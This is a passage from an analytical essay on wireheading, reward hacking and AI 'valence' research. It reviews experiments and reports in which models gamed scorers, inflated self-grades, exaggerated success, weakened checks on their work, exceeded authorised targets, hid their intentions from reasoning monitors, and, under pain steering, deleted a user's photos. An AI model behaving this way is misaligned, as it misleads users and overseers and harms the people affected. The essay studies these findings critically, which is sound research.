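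Metoyer suggested an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about once every seven steps, or 91 times in a full attempt. That keeps its needs low and probably earns most of the 0.75, so it has little left to gain except by reaching the goal, which it rarely does. The relief from each press may also mask the occasional reward for finishing. The trained agents ended up acting almost at random. Depending on the group, they pressed the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent by chance.

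Metoyer thinks it is safer to say that the failed agents didn't learn the task than that they learned to tamper, so they don't closely resemble rats that keep pressing a lever for reward. Most of them, 77 in all, had reached the goal by luck early in training, but only seven of these had partly learned to reach it before they declined. The experiment supports the claim that easy reward stops a mind from acquiring useful skills. It is much weaker evidence about whether a mind that already has such skills would stop using them once it could reward itself.

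It also weakens the case for the far-sighted wirehead, at least for minds trained this way. Ring and Orseau's agents always plan well, so they work whenever work serves their reward. The trained agents never discovered that working would have earned them twice as much reward.

### What a small charge changed

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press of the reset. The table shows one group of settings on the key-and-door task, and each row covers 20 training runs.

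| Agent's reward | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 11 | No reset |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 | No reset |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 | 6% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 | 4% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 | 1% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 | 0% |

Having needs helped the agents learn as long as they couldn't fake relief. Agents that could fake it by pressing a reset did worse than agents with no needs. A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the reset restored success in all 20 runs, but the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset, and in seven of the runs they still pressed it at least once per attempt on average.

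A charge of 0.1 was probably enough because an agent gains little by pressing again soon after a reset. Ten steps after a reset, each need has grown back to about 0.06, so another press relieves a drive of about 0.012, which is slightly more than a charge of 0.01 but far less than 0.1. At the higher charge, an agent would have to wait about 30 steps for its next press to relieve enough drive to offset the charge, and the shortest solution usually took 17. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep tampering at a charge of 0.1 and that only three of 20 runs would succeed.

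Rats also cut back sharply on brain stimulation when each pulse took more presses. If trained minds respond in the same way, they may keep working even with some access to direct reward, as long as pressing uses some energy or working time, as it would for most wireheads in a competitive world. But the agent in this experiment had no way to avoid the penalty for pressing. An agent that could tamper with that penalty as well as its needs would again be able to press without losing anything.

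The experiment covers two simple grid tasks and one learning method. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages agents to act at random, which could matter a great deal because the failures consisted of nearly random behaviour. He calculated only after the experiments that finishing the task was the best plan, and the calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it. A bug also hid door openings from the reward program during the first attempt in each training environment. Nine of the 23 hypotheses he registered in advance failed.

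### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting ran a similar comparison on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, an outside score determined the reward. In the second, the models also graded their own answers, but the grades had no effect. In the third, the models' own grades were the reward.

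Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its actual accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grades set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grades did not affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries, but close to zero or negative on the other tasks. More than half the inflation for summaries may therefore have been ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting suspect that the models inflated their grades most for summaries because it is unclear what makes a summary good, so honest attempts earned reward less reliably.

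Llama's summaries also got worse. Their accuracy, measured by how many words they shared with a reference summary, was about 0.05 when the model graded itself for reward and 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. However, the self-grading condition didn't reward good summaries, so Llama did not abandon a rewarded task as the grid agents did. It lost a skill that was no longer rewarded, which one would expect of almost any learner.

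Mistral inflated its grades too but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting conclude that a capable model may treat tampering and working as two separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add before the experiment, and 500 rounds of training were not enough to remove that ability. In either case, tampering didn't stop the model from working, perhaps because writing a high grade takes no time away from doing the sum.

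Basing the reward on a score given by someone else removed the incentive to inflate grades, though some overconfidence remained. The result may not carry over to larger models, which might not inflate their grades or might do so more subtly. Grading one's own answers is also a milder form of self-reward than changing one's own internal state, which other experiments have let language models do.

### Cheating in current models

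Developers train commercial models on tasks scored by a program, and the models have learned to cheat the scorers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on tests of models from several developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could read the whole scoring program, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run.

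The model understood what the user wanted. After it planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of attempts both with and without an instruction not to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that models playing puzzle games sometimes cheated even when the rules explicitly forbade it. By contrast, METR knew of only one person who had cheated in this way on its tasks, although it paid people for good scores.

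Later models continued to cheat, especially on hard problems. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks in early 2026 involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

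Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models on new problems whose answers were not available in the test environment. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's history and then across the computer's files. The searches were most common on the hardest problems. Gui attributes them to a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers.

Almost all of this behavior is reward hacking without wireheading, and some of the models worked hard at it. A model that spends an hour searching for an answer that isn't there poses little threat to competitors, but it is still working, and may put more effort into cheating than the task itself would have taken.

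### Whether the models want reward

A model that cheats doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. METR points out that its tests give the models no reward, so cheating on them must be a habit carried over from training. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it without becoming the goal.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether a model acts from habit or from concern with what the scoring program rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the program rewarded finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents stating that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cared only about the promise, the documents should have made no difference.

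The experiment used versions of o3 that had received no safety training. A version from early in its reward training broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that finishing earned reward, and 24 per cent when it believed that honesty earned reward. For a later version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. More reward training had therefore widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78, making the model much more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. This is evidence against the hope that training usually leaves a model caring about the world and indifferent to its score.

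In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models in a simulated world that displayed a running balance of their earnings. The models neglected their real task to raise the balance, and when the experimenters changed which actions the display rewarded, the models switched to those actions. When the display rewarded unsafe actions that the models normally avoided, they chose them, and they went back to safe ones when it was hidden. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

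Che and Wu call this an addiction, but a drug has the same effect on an addict whether or not he works, whereas a model that seeks a high score works well when the score depends on good work and badly when it doesn't. The model's productivity, and therefore its ability to compete, depends largely on whoever scores it.

### What developers and customers select for

Developers have a commercial reason to select against cheating, since a customer whose program passes its tests but doesn't work properly will have to pay someone to repair it. METR notes that reward hacking hurts users and therefore developers' profits. It appeared in several companies' models anyway, which suggests that it isn't easy to remove.

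Recent models cheat less on some tests. One test uses coding problems that have no honest solution, so any model that appears to succeed must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of the problems, against 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

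OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger change. OpenAI gave its models cybersecurity tasks that were difficult or impossible and checked whether they would attack anything beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. The announcement quotes a trading firm that praises the model's code for needing less rework and a legal software company that praises the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI chose these quotations to sell the model, but they show which qualities it expects buyers to pay for.

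The improvement was smaller in a broader test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Developers evidently select against some of this behaviour but haven't eliminated it.

Selection can also favor models that cheat when buyers or developers choose models by their scores. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, partly because Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same software. A buyer who saw only the higher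 figure would have thought Sol was far ahead of its rivals.

Widely used benchmarks have the same weakness. Rogero cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one such benchmark, in which the coding company Cursor judged that 63 per cent of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. The podcast host Wiblin argues that developers in effect train models to convince people that a problem is solved. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy collapsed when wrong answers earned as much as right ones. A benchmark that gives copied answers the same credit as original ones creates the same kind of incentive.

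Customers also encounter this cheating. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe. Customers who notice can switch to another model, but exaggerated success is hard to notice.

### Whether the cheating stops or becomes harder to see

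A developer can punish only the cheating it detects. Suppose 100 versions of a model cheat, 90 crudely and 10 subtly, and each round of tests catches 90 per cent of the crude cheats and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. If the developer discards every version it catches, 18 cheats remain after one round and nine after two, eight of them subtle. The number caught would fall from 82 in the first round to fewer than two in the third, while the number present at the start of those rounds would fall only from 100 to nine.

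Real training could be worse than this, because models can learn new ways to cheat. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained against a monitor that read their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which learning to cheat made a model more deceptive in general. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

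The latest models are also harder to check. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that told it to. OpenAI noted in its system card that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that more dangerous behaviour would also have been visible. It said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults.

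Højmark and colleagues point out that training does not penalise a model that wants reward if it correctly predicts what its scorer will approve. More varied tests would not help if the model could also predict what would be approved in those. In their experiments, some models recognised the test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by removing opportunities to cheat instead of punishing attempts. METR recommends using detected cheats to find and repair faults in the scoring program, so that cheating no longer earns reward. Like the charge on the reset button, a repair applies whether or not anyone is watching. But repairs can lag behind new ways of cheating. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one route to leaked answers, its agents tried others.

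An AI that abandoned its task to press a reward button would be much easier to catch than one that faked its test results. Developers would probably discard idle wireheads long before subtle cheats, and any that survived would be those that kept working while someone was checking.

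## What language models do when they can change their own state

A model that cheats on a test changes its score without necessarily changing its internal state. In 2026, several research groups built a closer counterpart to the rat's lever by letting models alter their own internal states.

Most of them used activation steering. As a language model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a topic or a mood, and then add that pattern while the model is running. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave models short first-person passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness. They then calculated

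*v* = (average activations for pleasant passages) − (average activations for unpleasant passages)

and removed the parts of *v* that also vary a great deal in neutral text. Adding *v* is positive steering, and subtracting it is negative steering. Under positive steering, an open model called OLMo-2-32B described an imaginary place as a serene forest with birdsong. Under negative steering, it described flickering lights and a crushing silence. Like current from an electrode, steering acts on the model directly, and nothing in the prompt mentions it.

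### Whether the state affects later choices

Berg and Kaiser first tested whether a steered state affected a model's choices after the steering stopped. The model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. They steered it only during visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely.

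The cheerful or gloomy wording of the model's own descriptions could have influenced its choices. In a second version, the researchers therefore had each model write all the descriptions without steering, then steered it only while it reread those about one zone. The words were the same in every condition, and only the model's stored record of its earlier computation differed. In five of the seven models tested, choices still shifted with the strength of the steering.

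However, the models did not seem to treat the state as their own. Steering changed a model's choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also changed which zone the model expected a third person, who had never seen either one, to choose. The models apparently learned that a zone was good, not that they had felt good there. A wirehead cares about its own state, so this is evidence of something weaker than wireheading.

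The link between state and choice was weak in the earliest version of OLMo and grew mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The pattern for good and bad moods existed before that training. Developers may therefore have some control over how strongly such states influence a model.

### Removing a bad state but not seeking a good one

Berg and Kaiser then gave OLMo-2-32B control of the steering. They told the model it was in a technical configuration session, applied an unexplained "adjustment", and let it see how its writing changed. Next they cleared the adjustment and offered two tools, one to apply it again and one to remove it. The first of the eight rounds had no steering, but from the second round on, the steering came back unless the model used a tool to change it.

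| Steering imposed | Share of turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | 35% |
| Negative, half strength | 21% |
| Positive | 4 to 5% |
| Random pattern | 7% |

The model was much less likely to give itself positive steering. It did so in the first round of 13.5 per cent of conversations (27 of 200) after trying it at full strength, and 10 per cent (20 of 200) when it had not previously received any steering. It tries an unfamiliar tool in roughly 10 per cent of conversations anyway. The difference between the two conditions could easily be chance, but a real difference of almost 10 percentage points would also fit these numbers, so the model may have a modest tendency to choose positive steering that the test was too small to detect.

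This looks more like taking a painkiller than pressing a pleasure lever. A mind that only removes bad states has little reason to neglect its work once it feels normal, and it may work better. But the model may also have been correcting its writing, as an editor would undo a setting that had filled a document with dread. The tool test did not separate the hidden state's effect from the text's. It also involved only one model and gave it no important job to abandon.

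Berg and Kaiser also summarise *Machinic psychopharmacology* (2026), in which Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute let two Qwen3 models steer themselves towards states including calm, anxiety, focus and creativity. The models did not usually use these tools during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work. Changing state in this way could make a model more competitive if it improves the next attempt, as a deep breath might after harsh criticism, or less competitive if it makes that attempt worse, as a drink might.

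### Harmful choices that did not bring relief

A mind in pain might do serious harm to make the pain stop. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pattern in 25 open models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, other negative emotions and harmless bodily sensations. To test this idea, they used the pattern to steer three Qwen 2.5 models and had them choose between two buttons. They had first trained these models to stop denying that they had feelings, because the two larger ones otherwise rarely engaged with the task.

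The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option over a switch connected to nothing.

| First option | No steering | Random pattern | Pain pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its pain | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Relieve its pain but delete the user's poems and family photos | 4% or less | 15% | 55% |
| Delete the user's poems and family photos, with no relief | 0% | 13% | 75% |

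The pain pattern made the model choose free relief less often, and the model deleted the photos less often when this brought relief. Both results are the opposite of what would be expected if its choices were aimed at relief. The model also chose to delete its own weights, the numbers that make it up, 75 per cent of the time when the alternative did nothing.

The steered models pressed a button again much less often if the first press had switched the steering off. This looked like relief-seeking, but the difference was almost as large when the researchers steered with a random pattern (52 percentage points) as when they steered with pain (58). The paper's earlier title said that models "act to relieve" the harm, whereas the revised title says only that they act on it.

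The model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it was not simply confused. But when the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that steering weakened the model's attention to consequences. A competitor in this condition would not be a wirehead, though it would be dangerous and unreliable.

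These results make it uncertain how widely Berg and Kaiser's finding applies. Tagliabue and colleagues also gave Qwen models a reset tool without explaining it, and did not see them seek relief at the usual steering strength. OLMo may be unusual, or the results may differ because the pain pattern leaves out much of what pain shares with other bad moods.

Asking the models would not settle the matter. OLMo sometimes removed negative steering in the same turn that it wrote that it had no personal experiences. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered a Qwen model with the pain pattern in 2,880 trials. The model never named the pain, although a simple statistical classifier could read it from the model's activations almost perfectly. A model that can't identify its own state would find it hard to plan how to change it, though it might still learn by trial and error which button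 to press.

### Drugs made for language models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, looked for things that models like. The researchers showed a model two conversations as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. From many such answers they gave each experience an average score μ and a spread σ. In a model of this kind, the probability of preferring A to B is

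P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. In one set of scores, coding came out at +0.70 and tedious tasks at −0.33. If both had a spread of 1, the model would prefer coding about 77 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues then designed inputs to score as high as possible, which they called euphorics. For pictures, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted each pixel to raise the model's predicted preference. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, the score for one model rose from about −2 to +4.5 over 500 steps, and passed that of the best natural picture after about 75. The results look like noise to people, but the Center for AI Safety reports that models described kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces when shown them. Models ranked these pictures above nearly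 all of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

To test whether models would seek out the euphoric pictures, the researchers gave them a choice of four unlabelled options in each of 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric pictures, two to ordinary pictures that the model liked more or less, and one to pictures designed to be as unpleasant as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Three models chose the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

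The Center for AI Safety calls this addiction-like, but it is also much like a diner always ordering the same dish. Addiction means continuing even when that requires giving up something important. None of the four options here was useful work, and the models gave up only other pictures.

In another experiment, models had to act against their safety training to get euphoric pictures. They were more willing to carry out unsafe requests when researchers offered the pictures as a reward, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 5. The promise of more euphorics therefore seldom overcame the models' safety training. If this result carried over to ordinary work, an employer who rewarded a model with euphorics would not get much extra effort.

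Euphorics caused no meaningful drop in the models' performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, conversation, programming and following instructions. This gives some support to the view that lasting pleasure can leave work intact, at least for functional valence. But the models didn't have to do anything to get the pictures, and some of Rossi and Stutz's rats neglected food and water only when they had to press for stimulation. A fairer test of wireheading would let a model interrupt its work at any time to fetch another picture.

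A picture designed for one model had little or no effect on others. If this also holds between successive versions of the same model, retraining could remove such a drug's appeal, and its makers would have to design a new one.

Capability tests may also miss damage to a model's judgement of its own work. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov. They trained a small model to find rewarding squares in a maze and extracted the pattern that went with success. Adding this pattern made models more confident in their answers to unrelated questions and more willing to do what users asked, while adding the pattern for failure sent them into loops of self-doubt. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns that making a model seem better or worse off across all its behaviour tends to conflict with preserving its ability to tell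 success from failure. Pearce's happy worker fixes the roof because a leak still lowers her mood, but a model that registered every answer as a success would have no such signal to correct a mistake.

### Bliss without a button

Models can also drift into blissful language without steering or specially designed inputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that when two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to move from philosophy to gratitude, cosmic unity and sometimes near silence. This "spiritual bliss" attractor state, as Anthropic called it, sometimes appeared even when the researchers had assigned a task, so of these cases it comes closest to a model abandoning its work for something that sounds pleasant. But neither copy had a reward it could trigger. The blissful text also doesn't show that a state of positive valence caused it, since two agreeable speakers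 may simply amplify each other's enthusiasm.

### Whether any of this is valence

Williams argues that researchers have not yet shown that language models have even functional valence. He accepts that they have found internal states that vary from positive to negative, differ in strength and respond predictably to events, but preferences or beliefs could have the same properties. A chess player can know that she is winning without enjoying it, and an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being hurt.

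The way researchers ask can also affect the answer. Asking which experience made a model happier assumes that it can be happy, so the model may answer as if it can. Ren and colleagues also found that models given a way to end conversations tended to end the ones they gave low scores. Williams suggests instead that models have learned which topics are inappropriate, which leads them both to leave such conversations and to call them unhappy. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes the philosopher Jeff Sebo as saying it is unclear whether the system is expressing feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

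Valence should also motivate actions meant to change the state itself, such as taking a painkiller for a headache. Williams notes that none of the three main papers he examined tested for this. Berg and Kaiser's reset tool, which they described four weeks later, comes close to such a test. OLMo's use of it is some evidence of functional negative valence. OLMo was indifferent to the other tool, so there is much less evidence of functional positive valence.

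He also expects a mind to represent its own pleasure differently from other people's. Anthropic researchers found that one of its models used the same emotion patterns for itself, its users and fictional characters, which fits the result with Maya. The pain pattern is evidence for his view, because in all 25 models it responded more to abuse aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that it may track the pain of whoever is about to speak, and Ferrara's measurements contradict the finding in the later layers of the models he tested.

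*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement. It proposes testing whether several measures agree. Euphorics do fairly well on this test because, although the researchers optimised them only for choices, one model's average rating of its own happiness also rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. The paper also proposes testing whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Euphorics do less well on this test, since their effect on unsafe requests was small.

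A model that compulsively fetched pictures instead of finishing its work would lose customers even if fetching them felt neither good nor bad. But the habit must also last for selection to act on it. In these experiments the models' weights stayed fixed while they used the tools, so anything a model learned about the tools was lost when the conversation ended. The grid agents with a reset button, by contrast, had it throughout their training. If a developer trained a language model on conversations in which it had steered itself, the habit could enter its weights, and every copy of the model would then have it.

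## Whether positive valence is cheap enough to survive selection

Pressing a reward button takes time that a mind could spend working, but a mind that feels better all day may lose no time. Under Pearce's gradients of well-being, for example, a homeowner would have as much to gain from fixing the roof as before. Whether such a mind survives competition depends on how large a disadvantage its extra pleasure creates, and a very small one could take thousands of years to matter.

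### Adding the same amount to every reward

If a software agent's reward has anything to do with how it feels, the simplest way to raise its hedonic baseline would be to add a constant, *k*, to every reward. With a discount factor of γ, a bonus of *k* at every step for ever is worth

*k* + γ*k* + γ²*k* + … = *k* / (1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding a constant bonus *k* to the reward at every step raises the value of every plan by *k*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95 and *k* is 1, the increase is 20. Suppose repairing the roof is worth 30 to a caretaker robot and neglecting it is worth 25. With the bonus, they are worth 50 and 45, so the robot still prefers the repair by 5. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a shift leaves the ranking of plans unchanged in a never-ending task.

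To leave behavior unchanged, the bonus must depend only on time. Suppose a short repair takes one hour and gives a reward of 1, while a long repair takes three hours and gives a reward of 4. A robot that maximizes reward per hour chooses long repairs, which give 1.33 per hour. A bonus of 1 per repair would make it switch to short repairs, which would then give 2 per hour, compared with 1.67 for long ones. A bonus of 1 per hour would raise both rates equally, so the robot would still choose long repairs.

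The result also fails when a task can end. Suppose a task takes five steps, pays a prize of 10 on the fifth and then stops, along with all further reward. The agent can finish it, linger for ever without finishing, or quit after one step without the prize. With γ at 0.95, the three plans are worth:

| Bonus per step | Finish | Linger | Quit | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5.4 | −60 | −3 | Quit |
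| 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| +0.5 | 10.4 | 10 | 0.5 | Finish |
| +1 | 12.7 | 20 | 1 | Linger |

Without a bonus, finishing is worth 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.1. A bonus of 1 per step adds 4.5 to the value of finishing, because the agent collects it for only five steps, but adds 20 to the value of never finishing. If the bonus is above about 0.53, the agent does better by never finishing.

Programmers have run into this problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias, which positive rewards encourage, and termination bias, which negative rewards encourage. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for them, in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the task.

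Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, found survival bias in a recommendation system. The system had to lead a user towards a chosen film or book through up to ten suggestions, and each extra suggestion earned a positive reward on average. Within a few hundred training updates, it was producing nearly identical series of the maximum length for everyone, because it had learned to prolong the series before it learned what to recommend. Subtracting the average reward from each step removed the incentive to add suggestions just for length, and the recommendations improved.

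A happy worker can avoid this problem if her pleasure continues after the job is done. In the example, finishing would then be worth 8.1 + 20 = 28.1, against 20 for lingering. Software that shuts down when it submits its work gets no pleasure afterward, so a positive baseline gives it a reason to delay.

A mind with a higher baseline also loses more by dying. Suppose a mind can try for a prize of 10 at a 10 per cent risk of dying, and the rest of its life is worth 20*k*. It should try only if 0.9 × 10 is more than 0.1 × 20*k*, which means *k* must be below 4.5. A blissful mind would therefore refuse some gambles that a less happy rival would take. That caution would help a lineage in which everyone faces the same danger, but would put it at a disadvantage where taking risks is more successful.

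### What a large bonus does to learning

In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best plan for an agent that already knows what each plan is worth. But a learner has to estimate these values, and a large constant can hide the differences between them. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent moves around a cycle of three states, earning 3 on one move and nothing on the others. With γ at 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner could estimate each value to within 2 per cent and still rank them wrongly. If it first subtracts its average reward of 1 per step, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which are much easier to tell apart.

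This subtraction is called reward centring. Naik and colleagues tested it on a program that accepted or rejected jobs arriving at a bank of servers. Accepted jobs earned between 1 and 8 points, depending on priority. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy was the same in all five, but the ordinary learner behaved very differently in each. With centring, it learned about equally well in every version.

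The damage can be severe in larger systems. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to walk, swim and reach for objects, using four learning methods on 15 tasks. They then tested the effect of adding 100 to every reward, which is many times what a trained walking robot usually earned in a step. This lowered average performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of method and task, and some robots did worse than if they had moved at random. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, so the harm comes from the size of the constant and would affect a uniformly miserable learner as much as a uniformly happy one.

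Centring removed the harm caused by the constant in these experiments too. It does not completely solve the problem of large values, because performance still fell somewhat when Wan and colleagues made the agents more patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that one version of centring can become unstable in deep learning, and that updating the average differently reduces the instability. A simpler version keeps a running average of the rewards received, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) cites evidence that it can work just as well. Keeping one extra number takes very little computation.

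Adding a positive constant to every reward can also make a learner explore less. Most learners start with estimates of each action's value near zero. If every action gives a positive reward, the first one a learner tries soon looks better than those it hasn't tried, so it keeps choosing that one. Negative rewards have the opposite effect, making untried actions look better. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, showed that shifting rewards is equivalent to changing these starting estimates. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, a negative shift helped the learner find the reward much sooner.

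A designer can cancel this effect by raising the learner's starting estimates by *k*/(1 − γ), so that it expects the bonus from untried actions too. To avoid the same effect, a mind that is blissful from the start would need to begin by expecting bliss from every action.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offer an explanation of why evolution did not give people a constant bonus of happiness. Their paper *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. In their model, a hunter-gatherer chooses how to look for fruit. How much she finds depends on her choice and on luck, and she picks the option she expects to make her happiest. Natural selection favors the rule for turning fruit into happiness that leads her to the most fruit.

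In the model, her brain has two limits. Her happiness must stay between a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1, and she can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount. If that amount is 0.02 and her happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 100 fruits, she can't distinguish options less than 2 fruits apart. But if this season's options all yield between 40 and 60 fruits, a rule that spreads her happiness over only that range lets her notice a difference of 0.4 fruits.

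Rayo and Becker prove that, as a forager gets better at telling her options apart, the best rule for setting her happiness approaches a single step. She is fully happy if she finds at least as much as she could expect from her best choice, and fully unhappy otherwise. What she can expect changes with her circumstances, so the step must move too. In one version of the model, the step is set at what she found last time plus any rise in what her neighbours found. If she and her neighbours all start finding ten more fruits a day, she is no happier than before. Her average happiness is the same in every period, and only luck moves her above or below that average.

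This explains why success brings so little lasting happiness, but it doesn't rule out a high baseline. Rayo and Becker set the range from 0 to 1 for convenience, and a range from 70 to 71 would produce the same choices. If the range instead narrowed, with the floor rising to 0.7 while the ceiling stayed at 1, the smallest difference she could notice this season would grow from 0.4 fruits to 1.3.

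In the draft of their paper, Rayo and Becker also consider what happens if the body works best at some neutral level of happiness, as it does with blood sugar. In the simplest case, the penalty for any departure from neutral is half the square of the departure. Ordinary ups and downs then carry an average penalty of 0.5 in the model's units. Raising the baseline by *k* without changing the ups and downs brings the average penalty to (1 + *k*²)/2, which is 1 when *k* is 1 and 5 when *k* is 3. If brains are like this, the penalty is small for moderate cheerfulness but large for ecstasy. But Rayo and Becker assumed this penalty and did not measure it, and an engineer who could move the neutral level would avoid it.

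### Contented agents that stop looking

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that judge rewards by comparison. Each agent ran for 2,500 steps on a 7 × 7 grid with walls, traps and one square of food, which paid 1 point for every step the agent spent there. Some agents learned from these points directly. Others learned from the points minus a fixed aspiration level, so at an aspiration level of 0.9, food counted as 0.1 and an empty square as −0.9. The best agents with an aspiration level collected 2,097 points on average, compared with 1,322 for the best agents without one.

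Subtracting a fixed aspiration from the reward is the same as adding a negative constant, and it helped for the reason Sun and colleagues give: the agent came to value empty squares less than unexplored ones, so it kept moving until it found the food. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would get a small positive reward on every empty square and would probably never find the food.

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent feels as a rough measure of its happiness. By that measure, the comparing agent was more successful but less happy. Ignoring the weights the researchers put on each kind of reward, its lifetime total was 2,097 − (0.9 × 2,500) = −153, compared with 1,322 for the less successful agent. They conclude that the agents that earn the most tend to be moderately unhappy for part of their lives.

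Habituation also helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents that learned from the points alone collected 840 points, those that compared collected 2,669, and those that also habituated to what they expected collected 2,846. The agents without comparison came to value the old food square so highly that they stayed there long after the food had gone.

Too much discontent was also harmful. On a larger grid, where eating sent the agent back to its starting point, some comparing agents had been disappointed there so often that they began to put off eating to avoid going back.

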